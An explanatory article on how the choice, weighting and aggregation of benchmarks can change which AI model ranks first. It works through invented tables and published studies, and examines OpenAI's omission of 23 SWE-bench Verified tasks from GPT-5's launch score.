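# How the Choice of Benchmarks Can Distort Averaged Comparisons of AI Models

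## How an average of test scores produces a ranking

Researchers, developers and buyers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks may be chemistry exam questions, bugs to fix in a software project, or long documents to analyse. The scoring rule turns a model's answers into a number, usually the percentage it got right. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods.

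A model that leads on one benchmark may trail on another, so publishers often average each model's scores on several benchmarks and rank the models by the result. This averaged comparison is convenient, but leaving some tests out, keeping tests that all the best models have mastered, or adding tests in one language can change which model comes first.

Labs, independent evaluators and the operators of public leaderboards all publish material of this kind. A lab usually announces a new model with a release table, which lists benchmark scores the lab has compiled itself. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, describes benchmarks as central to the release and marketing of AI tools. Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis and Vals AI test many labs' models and publish an index. Hugging Face, which hosts openly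 available models, started its Open LLM Leaderboard because one of its teams had tried to reproduce published results and found it nearly impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the published scores came without reproducible code, and mostly from prompts or set-ups that gave the model its best chance. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order, which removes one source of unfairness, although someone still has to choose the tests.

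### From answers to one number

A benchmark score is itself an average over tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A score can estimate either, but its estimate of generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

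An averaged comparison repeats the operation one level up. Each benchmark gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, define a model's aggregate score as the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose model A scores a₁, a₂, … aₙ on n benchmarks, model B scores b₁, b₂, … bₙ, and the weights are w₁, w₂, … wₙ. Subtracting B's aggregate from A's gives

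**gap in the average = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)**

where a gap is the difference between two models' scores, on one benchmark or in the average. In a plain average every weight is 1/n. A benchmark on which the two models tie adds nothing to the gap, whatever its weight, and leaving a benchmark out amounts to setting its weight to zero and sharing that weight among the others. The formula also needs a score from both models on every benchmark. A comparison of many models therefore has to keep to the common set, meaning the benchmarks on which every compared model has a score, or deal with the holes in some other way.

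The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a current example of an averaged score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by Artificial Analysis, describes version 5.0.1 as nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25% of the total. The weights differ within categories. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to open-source software, has a weight of 15%, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, has a weight of 5%. Sebastian Raschka lists the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

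One of the nine benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, is scored with an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo is a scale from chess based on head-to-head comparisons. To include this rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A difference of 100 Elo points thus becomes 5 points out of 100 on that benchmark and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points in the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled the effect of the same difference without changing the stated weight of 15%.

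### Equal weights, unequal influence

In general, as in the Elo case, a benchmark's weight multiplies the gap between models' scores, and these gaps are much larger on some benchmarks than on others. A benchmark's spread is the distance between the compared models' highest and lowest scores on it. If all the models score between 92 and 94 on one test and between 40 and 80 on another, the second test can move the average up to twenty times as far when both have equal weight. The first test is probably saturated, meaning that the best models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably.

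Statisticians know the problem from university league tables and development indices. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who rates staff by the plain average of three uncorrelated indicators (publications, teaching and administrative work). Publications have a variance of 7, and the other two have a variance of 1 each. The squared correlation with the final rating is then 7/9, or 0.778, for publications and 1/9, or 0.111, for each of the others. (The paper prints 0.016 instead of 0.111, which must be an error, since the three values have to add up to 1 when the indicators are uncorrelated.) Publications therefore have seven times the influence of teaching, even though the formula weights them equally.

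Equalising the variances only partly fixes this. In the dean's other case, all three indicators have the same variance, but teaching and administration correlate with each other at 0.7. The squared correlations with the rating are now 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two, so teaching and administration dominate. AI benchmarks are also often correlated. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average rank correlation of 0.73 among 15 of them. If all tests were equally correlated, they would still have equal influence. A group of tests gains extra influence when its members agree with one another more than with the rest. An obvious candidate is a language-specific suite, which is a group of benchmarks written in or about one language and its culture, such as C-Eval and CMMLU for Chinese.

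*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how some tasks counted more than others in older machine-learning benchmarks. A suite of 19 image tasks included two that used the same pictures, which gave that kind of picture extra weight. In collections of Atari video games, programs scored orders of magnitude higher than humans on a few games, and those scores dominated the mean. According to the paper, plain averaging also implicitly gives more weight to tasks where scores have more room to improve.

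Rescaling scores before averaging them also changes how much each test influences the average. When Hugging Face rebuilt its leaderboard in 2024, it began to count a score at the level of random guessing as 0 and a perfect score as 100. Guessing on two-option questions yields about 50, so rescaling doubles every gap between scores above that level. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with free-form answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. On raw scores, A has the higher average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, A's 52 becomes 4, and B's 40 counts as 0 because it is below chance, so B leads 5 to 2. If scores below chance could be negative, B's 40 would become −20 and A would stay ahead.

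### An invented table and four averages

The next table shows invented scores for two models, A and B, on six tests. Both models have nearly mastered two of the tests, two are hard, and two are in a single language.

| Invented test | Model A | Model B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered 1 | 92 | 93 | −1 |
| Nearly mastered 2 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| Hard 1 | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Hard 2 | 48 | 44 | +4 |
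| Language 1 | 78 | 88 | −10 |
| Language 2 | 74 | 83 | −9 |

The gaps add up to −9, an average of −1.5, so B leads on the plain average of all six tests. Other averages of the same scores give different results.

| What goes into the average | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six tests | 75.2 | 76.7 | B by 1.5 |
| Without the two language tests | 74.75 | 72.25 | A by 2.5 |
| The two language tests counted as one | 75.0 | 74.9 | A by 0.1 |
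| The two hard tests alone | 55.0 | 49.5 | A by 5.5 |

Counting the two language tests as one changes only the weights, but that is enough to change which model leads. In the six-test average, the language tests hold a third of the weight but account for 19 of the 31 points of difference between the models, added up across tests regardless of which model is ahead. The nearly mastered tests hold another third and account for 1 point. If the four other tests share the remaining weight equally, the lead changes when the language tests hold about 21% of the total. They hold 33% when counted separately and 20% when counted as one test.

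Each of these averages is computed correctly, but they measure different things. The six-test average gives one language a third of the weight, which may be about right for a company whose customers mostly speak it. Dropping the language tests makes sense for a buyer who will never use that language. Averaging only the hard tests compares the models where scores still have room to differ, but the result depends on just two tests. Removing each test in turn, known as a leave-one-out check, is one way to find out how much a lead depends on any single test.

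Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for warming. If that is right, the scores alone cannot show that one of the four is the true measure of which model is better, because they cannot settle whether B's 10 points on a language test outweigh A's 7 on a hard one. Using a plain average means assuming that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on the other. Oh (2026), in *Position*, concludes that a model that has the best mean score but loses on most tasks is best only "under one particular aggregation, on one particular set of datasets".

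### Tasks, combining rules and benchmarks

In the invented table, the benchmarks and their weights varied. A ranking can also change if someone chooses different tasks within a benchmark or a different rule for combining scores. When a ranking looks odd, it helps to distinguish between these causes.

A ranking can depend on the mix of tasks within a benchmark. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software faults. Two leading entries had success rates of 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two faults. These rates count every fault equally, so projects that contribute more faults have more influence than they would if every project had equal weight. In practice, noise was a larger obstacle than weighting. Of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten entries, Huang found 5 with a stable winner, 1 in which the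 weighting of projects mattered, and 39 in which the difference was too small or too uncertain to support a conclusion. The mix of tasks had a clearer effect in *The Flaw of Averages* (2025), which reports the results of thinning out over-represented subject areas within benchmarks. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, shifted substantially, while accuracy on BoolQ stayed comparatively stable.

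The combining rule can matter as much as either. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in making code run faster, uses a harmonic mean, which is computed from the sum of the reciprocals of the task scores. A score of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while the minimum score of 0.001 adds 1,000. In the submissions that *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. A difference in rank may therefore reflect a few near-total failures.

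Rank aggregation combines the models' places on each benchmark, or their pairwise wins, instead of their scores, so the result doesn't depend on how spread out each benchmark's scores are. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports an average rank alongside the average accuracy. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) counts the mean win rate among the rules that are harder to manipulate, because a model has to improve across a broader set of comparisons. However, as Longjohn and colleagues note, ranks discard the distances between scores. A win by a tenth of a point on a saturated benchmark counts as much as a win by twenty points on a hard one.

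A score or rank alone doesn't show how many questions it is based on. In a simulation by Longjohn and colleagues, two models tie on tests of 10,000 and 20,000 questions, and one answers 15 more questions correctly on a test of 200. The plain average puts that model 2.5 points ahead, entirely because of those 15 answers, but the 95% interval runs from 1.0 point behind to 5.9 points ahead. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) warns that averaging a benchmark of about 10,000 questions with one of about 100 probably gives a worse comparison than using the large one alone. It recommends dividing the gap between models on each benchmark by its standard error before combining the results, so that noisy gaps shrink. Instead of averaging, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates model ability and benchmark difficulty together from 41 benchmarks, so that models tested on different benchmarks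 can be compared on one scale.

Publishers choose and weight benchmarks according to what they want to know. Vals AI's *Vals Index* weights economic sectors by their share of US GDP. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and healthcare, which weight capabilities by how often they come up in that field's work. Its general Intelligence Index is primarily an English-language suite, and Artificial Analysis publishes results for 16 languages in a separate Multilingual Index. If the invented table were split the same way, A would rank first in the main index and B's advantage would appear in the multilingual one.

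## Recomputed leaderboards: how often a different subset gives a different winner

Removing tests from the average changed the leader in the invented table, and researchers have run the same experiment on real leaderboards. They keep the scores unchanged, average different subsets of the tests, and see which model comes first. How often the leader changes depends heavily on how they choose the subsets. Rankings look more stable when researchers go through all possible subsets than when they search for the one that most favours a particular model.

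### All combinations of eight language tasks

SuperGLUE is a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. In 2021 Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of 55 models on it and re-ranked the models for every combination of tasks. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, and six different models came first in at least one of them. The 70 selections also produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three models, and about as many of the top five.

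Six different models won across the 70 selections, but that doesn't show how often each one won. One model could have led in 65 selections and the other five in one each. The paper also lists ten example selections for a smaller group of ten models. Switch Transformer leads that group on all eight tasks together but comes first in only three of the ten examples, while MoE comes first in four. These examples are illustrations, so they don't give a rate either. They do show that the lower end of the table is steadier than the top, since three of the ten models never reach the top five.

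On other leaderboards in the paper, the winner similarly depends on which tasks are included. VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks, has one category for ordinary photographs, one for specialist images such as medical scans, and one for the structure of a scene. Among 32 models, each category had a different winner. Ranking the models on one task at a time produced 12 different winners, and ranking them on each of the 171 possible pairs of tasks produced 20.

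Long Range Arena tests models on long inputs. BigBird has the highest average across the five tasks in the analysis, and it still leads if either text classification or document retrieval is removed. But the plain Transformer leads if the path-finding task is removed, and Sparse Transformer leads if the removed task is ListOps, which tests nested operations on lists. The paper lists results for 26 combinations of the five tasks, and seven models come first in at least one of them.

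These suites all have a fixed list of tasks, but research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had no standard list, and researchers chose their own datasets, measures and ways of splitting the data. Dehghani and colleagues cite a case in which the same methods swapped places in the ranking when the measure changed. They call this situation "rigging the lottery", although they think many researchers do it without realising.

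### Choosing datasets to favour one method

Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, tested how high a method could rank if someone chose the datasets to favor it. They compared 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series of measurements, such as monthly sales, ranging from repeating last season's value to large neural networks. They measured each method's percentage error on 13 public datasets (the paper's table lists 14), then searched for the selections of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

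With four datasets, which the paper describes as typical for the field, 6 of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and 10 (77%) could make the top three, depending on which datasets were chosen. With three datasets, 7 methods (about 54%) could come first and 12 (about 92%) could make the top three. With six datasets, 77% of the methods could still make the top three.

Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, but it would come out best in a comparison on five datasets chosen to favor it. TCN, another neural network with the same range, could come out best on six. The methods with the best median ranks were NHITS, also a neural network, and ETS, a classical smoothing method whose rank varied less across datasets.

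These percentages show what someone could do by choosing datasets after seeing all the results. There are 715 ways to choose four of the 13 datasets, and a method counts as a potential winner if even one of those choices puts it first. The percentages are therefore little evidence of how often an honest but narrow choice of datasets gives the wrong winner. The figure that comes closest is in the paper's abstract, which reports that testing on six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

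*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, gives an earlier demonstration using a method its authors knew to be worthless. The method deletes the first quarter of each series, then compares what remains by ordinary Euclidean distance. It did not improve on the baseline across the whole archive, but it beat the baseline on all 20 datasets that the authors had picked to favor it. The paper adds that outsiders can hardly ever tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

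### How much of the change is chance

The winner can change even when the models have the same strengths. If two models are equally good, chance in the choice of questions will put one ahead on some tests and the other ahead on the rest. Recomputing the average over fewer tests will then often change the leader.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how often the winner changes when the tasks within a single benchmark are resampled. For SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 software faults, they used a snapshot with 173 entries, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%. They drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on that draw, repeating the process 5,000 times. The two leaders came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The leading tier contained thirteen entries that can't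 be ranked against one another using the benchmark. The draws were smaller than the full benchmark, for technical reasons to do with near-ties, so the order probably varied a little more than it would across fresh sets of 500 tasks.

The same calculation suggests that the leaders' score is about 0.9 points too high, because coming first is partly luck. In 2025 the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined, 12 had more than one model in the leading tier. Chance must also explain some of the changes of winner on SuperGLUE and in the forecasting study, but neither study separates it from real differences between tasks.

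### Benchmarks as elections

So far the rule for combining scores has mostly been the plain average. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) examines this rule by comparing a benchmark suite to an election, with the models as candidates and the tasks as voters. Suites that average scores are called cardinal, and they resemble an election in which voters give each candidate a mark. Suites that use rank aggregation are called ordinal, because the voters only put the candidates in order. HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford, is an ordinal suite that ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task.

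Win rates avoid the problem of spread, but a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. The following invented scores show how adding a weak model, C, can reverse the order of A and B.

| Invented task | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Task 2 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Task 3 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Task 4 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
| Task 5 | 50 | 56 | 52 |
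| Average score | 68.0 | 64.4 | 44.8 |
| Mean win rate without C | 60% | 40% | |
| Mean win rate with C | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Without model C in the comparison, A beats B on three of five tasks and leads with a mean win rate of 60% to B's 40%. C loses to B on every task but beats A on tasks 4 and 5, so adding it raises B's mean win rate to 70% and leaves A's at 60%. B now leads, although A's and B's results haven't changed and C is clearly the worst of the three. Their average scores stay the same, since a model's average depends only on its own results.

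Adding a model to a comparison can reverse the order of two models already in it. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. It ranked 15 models on world history by their average place in accuracy, response time and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. The paper found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

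A better rule based on ranks can't remove the problem entirely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet four reasonable demands at once when there are three or more candidates. In terms of benchmarks, the demands are:

- The rule has to produce a consistent ranking whatever orders the tasks give.
- If every task puts A above B, the final ranking does too.
- No single task always decides the result.
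- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on where C comes.

Mean win rate meets the second and third demands but fails the last, as the example shows. One fix is to compare only two models at a time and rank the one that wins more often first. C then no longer affects the comparison between A and B, but the results can form a cycle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

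Their main argument, though, is that Arrow's first requirement is too strict for benchmarks, because real measures don't produce every conceivable combination of orders. Suppose the models can be placed on one line, say from small and fast to large and accurate, and each measure has one best point on this line and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. Pairwise majorities then can't form a cycle. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked (about 41%). So a stable ranking is sometimes possible, and this can be tested in advance. But these results concern speed, length and accuracy on the same questions, and may not carry over to a set of accuracy benchmarks.

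### Diverse suites and stable rankings

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, and it doesn't say how unstable a given suite is. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of 18 existing suites. The first is diversity, or how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For n tasks and m models it is

**diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))**

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over all the tasks and the average total. If two tasks rank three models identically, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S is 8 and diversity is 0. If the second task reverses the order of the first, every total is 4, so S is 0 and diversity is 1.

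The second property is sensitivity, or how far the final ranking can move after a change that preserves the models' order on each task. For the seven suites that average scores, the change is to replace part of a task's answer key with random answers, which moves every model's expected score on that task towards the level of guessing. If a share α of the answers survives, a model's expected score s becomes αs plus an amount that is equal for all models, so the effect on the final ranking is the same as multiplying the task's weight by α. Sensitivity therefore measures how much the ranking can change under the worst possible weights, including weights close to zero.

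The first Open LLM Leaderboard had six varied tasks and a diversity of 0.82. The worst weights reversed 54% of pairs among the top 100 models and moved one model by 86% of the table's length. Even when every task kept at least half its weight, 13% of pairs reversed and one model moved about 45 places. SuperGLUE's diversity was only 0.13, and the worst weights reversed 12% of pairs. Across the seven suites and three artificial ones, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

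For the 11 suites based on win rates, the authors started with the top fifth of the models and added whichever weaker models most disturbed the order of those top models. In more than half of these suites, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker here, at 0.61, possibly because the authors had to estimate some missing scores.

Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. If the models rank in the same order on every task, no choice of weights can change that order, so a suite with zero diversity has zero sensitivity. In the measurements, no existing suite was both diverse and stable. Stability is therefore a poor goal on its own. A suite made of one task copied a hundred times would be perfectly stable but would measure only that task.

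### Small selections that keep the order

Running every model on every dataset is expensive, so some researchers look for a small subset that reproduces the full ranking. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, searched for such subsets among 112 time-series classification datasets on which 35 methods had scores. Their best approach represents each dataset by its statistical features and repeatedly adds the dataset least like those already selected, without using the methods' scores. Five datasets chosen this way gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.95 with the full one, where 1 would mean an identical order.

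Random selections also did well. Over selections of 2 to 20 datasets, the paper's totals work out to an average correlation of about 0.92 for random choice and 0.95 for the best strategy. These high correlations are compatible with the cherry-picking results because a correlation over 35 methods mostly reflects the large differences between good and bad methods, which almost any selection of datasets will show.

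Selections of datasets that reproduce the overall ranking almost perfectly can still often put the wrong method first. The study also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which by its usual definition is 1 if the right method comes first and at most one half if it doesn't. For random selections of time-series datasets it averages about 0.63, so on average at least about 37% of those selections must have had the wrong winner. On a suite of 57 language tasks, the strategy that best preserved the overall order scored only 0.44 on this measure, against 0.64 for random choice.

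The number of datasets needed also varies between fields. To reach a correlation of 0.9, a typical selection strategy needed about 5 datasets for time series and 5 or 6 for the language tasks, but 15 of the 30 available for recommender systems, where strategic selection was barely better than chance. Gusev and Zaytsev attribute this to the dataset descriptions, which were of little use for predicting which methods would do well.

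### Strengths that an average hides

Even a ranking that stays the same under every change of datasets may measure the wrong thing. TabArena compares 27 models on 51 spreadsheet-style datasets and ranks them mainly by Elo. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) added imaginary models to this leaderboard to see what kind of performance ranks highest. One that came sixth on every dataset took first place under both Elo and average rank. Another came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the others, and it missed the top ten under four of the leaderboard's five measures.

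Nine of the 27 real models were irreplaceable, meaning that each was significantly better than every other model on at least one dataset. One of them is CatBoost, which does poorly on many datasets but is unmatched on a few. RealMLP led the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared because it rarely did badly, but it isn't irreplaceable on any dataset and is among the best on only two. The count of nine may be somewhat too high, because the significance test compares results from repeated splits of the same data, and those results aren't independent.

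A model that performs steadily across datasets is a sensible default for unknown data, and Tschalzev and colleagues accept that the usual measures are good at finding one. But a company that knows what its data look like may do better with a specialized model from the middle of the leaderboard.

### Is the best average good enough?

Oh raises a similar concern about the phrase "state of the art", which researchers often use for whichever model has the best average. Oh compared the top models on ten leaderboards, pair by pair, and called a lead fragile if it failed any one of three tests:

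- **Size:** the average gap is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gaps on the individual tasks.
- **Consistency:** the leader wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- **Stability:** reversing the order requires removing more than a fifth of the tasks, starting with those that favour the leader most.

Between 39% and 75% of leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. The two general language-model leaderboards, HELM's MMLU and LiveBench, were among the steadier ones at 39% and 44%, and a forecasting leaderboard was the worst at 75%. Counting only the stability test, about 35% of leads failed on MMLU and 36% on LiveBench. Leads were most often fragile near the top of the table. On MMLU, 53% of pairs among the ten best models were fragile, compared with 20% among the best 60.

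The stability test is harsh because it removes the leader's best tasks rather than random ones, and few publishers would drop exactly those. If a model loses its lead in this test, the lead depends on a small part of the suite, and a reader would want to know whether that part matters for the intended use.

Many practitioners would object that they just need a good model and that the average finds one. Oh agrees that averages help to identify good models and that an engineer with a deadline can reasonably pick the top one, but doesn't think this justifies the broader claim that the model is superior. Someone who chooses a chemistry tutor by its overall MMLU score may get a model that is weak in chemistry. This reply seems right, but it mostly doesn't answer the practical objection. If two models have nearly the same average and the user has no special use in mind, choosing the wrong one does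 little harm.

Adding more tasks would not solve the problem. Oh drew smaller sets of subjects from MMLU and found that 30% of leads were fragile with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57. Oh argues that tasks in the same suite resemble one another, so adding more brings little independent evidence. A simpler reason is that all three tests use ratios, such as the share of tasks won, which don't improve just because a suite gets longer. A model that wins 55% of 10 similar tasks will probably win about 55% of 100. Although more tasks can't make a model with uneven strengths the best choice for every use, they do reduce the instability that comes from chance, which fits the forecasting result that six datasets mislead less often than three.

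## GPT-5 and the 23 coding tasks left out of its score

Which tasks a developer runs can also affect a single benchmark score, before anyone averages it with others. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults described earlier. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5, called it state of the art on key coding benchmarks, and reported 74.9%. OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, and a lead of 0.4 points on the full set is worth two tasks.

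In each task, the model receives a code repository from one of 12 Python projects and a description of a fault, and unit tests then check the model's fix. SWE-bench, the group behind the benchmark, and OpenAI selected the 500 tasks together. OpenAI stopped using them in 2026 because models had been trained on some of them, as its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

### What the two labs disclosed

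*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the omission in two notes. One, under a chart, mentions 23 problems "whose solutions did not reliably pass on our infrastructure". The other, under a table, says the same problems "could not run" there. These faults differ slightly, because an unreliable test, unlike one that can't run, sometimes gives the right verdict. In both versions the problem is with OpenAI's machines, not GPT-5's answers. The second note also names all 23 tasks. Seven come from Matplotlib (a plotting library), four from Sphinx (a documentation tool), and 12 from six other projects.

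Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) states in an appendix that the scores of all Claude 4 models cover the full 500 tasks, while OpenAI's cover a subset of 477. Anthropic published this before GPT-5 came out, so it must refer to OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had already used a fixed subset of 477 tasks for o3-mini, and used it again for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, from the same month, lists the same 23 omitted tasks by name. OpenAI therefore can't have picked them after seeing which ones GPT-5 failed.

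### Bounds on the full score

A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks amounts to about 357.3 solved tasks. (The fraction probably arises because OpenAI averages several attempts at each task. It made four attempts per task for o3.) If q is the percentage of the 23 omitted tasks that GPT-5 would have solved, then

**score on all 500 tasks = (477 × 74.9 + 23 × q) / 500 ≈ 71.5 + 0.046q**

The result depends on q as follows.

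| Omitted tasks solved by GPT-5 | GPT-5 on all 500 | Compared with Opus 4.1 (74.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 23 | 71.5 | Opus 4.1 ahead by 3.0 |
| 10 of 23 | 73.5 | Opus 4.1 ahead by 1.0 |
| 15 of 23 | 74.5 | Level |
| 17 of 23 | 74.9 | GPT-5 ahead by 0.4 |
| 23 of 23 | 76.1 | GPT-5 ahead by 1.6 |

The figures published in August therefore don't show which model solved more of the benchmark. GPT-5 keeps its lead if it solves 16 or more of the omitted tasks and loses it with 14 or fewer. Because GPT-5 solved about three quarters of the other tasks, failing all the omitted ones would lower its score by 3.4 points, while solving them all would raise it by only about 1.2.

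Comparing the models on OpenAI's 477 tasks, the set both were tested on, leaves a similar uncertainty about Opus 4.1's score. Opus 4.1 solved about 372.5 of the full 500 tasks. If those include all 23 of the tasks that OpenAI omitted, its score on the remaining 477 is 73.3%, and if they include none, it is 78.1%. Anthropic's announcement gives only the total, so readers can't tell where in that range the score lies.

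An omission of this size matters much less in an average over several benchmarks. The range from 71.5 to 76.1 is 4.6 points wide, which changes a simple average of nine benchmarks by at most about half a point. That can reverse the order of two models only if their averages are already nearly equal.

### Why 71.5% is not an estimate

The lower bound is the full score GPT-5 would get if it failed all 23 tasks. Even if the tasks were so hard that it had only a 30% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, the probability of failing all 23 would be about 1 in 3,700.

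The reason for the omission doesn't suggest that GPT-5 would fail the tasks either. If a correct solution doesn't reliably pass on OpenAI's machines, a good answer from GPT-5 could fail there too, and counting the task as a failure would penalise the model for a fault in the test set-up. Without more information, the natural guess is that GPT-5 would do as well on the 23 missing tasks as on the others, solving about 17 of them and keeping its score at 74.9%.

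A published lower bound is still useful to readers. OpenAI provided one for GPT-4.1, whose score falls from 54.6% to 52.1% if the omitted problems are "conservatively scored as 0". The GPT-5 announcement lists the same omitted tasks but gives no lower bound, although scoring them as 0 would lower GPT-5's score by 3.4 points, far more than its lead over Opus 4.1.

### Epoch AI's reply

The best defence of the omission is that it is ordinary and usually harmless. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research group runs the benchmark, calls such exclusions "fairly common". Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks but used all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its own infrastructure, typically because their tests need network access or a project's version conflicts with the software the task specifies. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026),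 an academic study of which information helps coding agents most, also filtered the set and kept 459 tasks.

The number of omitted tasks limits how much they can matter. Each one accounts for 0.2 points of the full score.

| Evaluation | Tasks run | Tasks omitted | Width of the possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 500 | 0 | 0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
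| Epoch AI's own runs | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| GPT-5 at launch (OpenAI) | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| *ORACLE-SWE* | 459 | 41 | 8.2 points |

Epoch AI also checked how its exclusions affect a real score. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, scores 59.9% on SWE-bench's own leaderboard, which includes all tasks, and would score 59.8% without the 16 that Epoch AI leaves out. These figures imply that the model solved about 10 of the 16, or roughly 60%, so the excluded tasks were about as hard for it as the rest. Eleven of the 16 had been solved by at least one model on that leaderboard, which makes the worst case of 3.2 points very unlikely.

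If OpenAI's 23 tasks were similar, including them would barely change GPT-5's score, and it would keep its lead. That is a reasonable starting assumption, and a better one than the lower bound. But the check covers Epoch AI's 16 tasks and a different model, so it doesn't measure the effect of leaving out OpenAI's 23. GPT-5 leads by only 0.4 points, so it would fall behind if it solved fewer than about 66% of the omitted tasks, compared with the 74.9% it solved of the others.

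The full set of 500 tasks is also imperfect. Although 93 software developers helped select the tasks, with three reviewing each one, Epoch AI has estimated that 5–10% contain errors. That would be 25 to 50 tasks, more than the 23 OpenAI left out.

### OpenAI's later score on all 500

In September 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for programming. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that the company had fixed the infrastructure problem that kept the missing tasks from running and would now use all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives the scores from that release as 74.5% for GPT-5-Codex and 72.8% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) repeats the 72.8% figure in a table labelled as covering all 500 problems.

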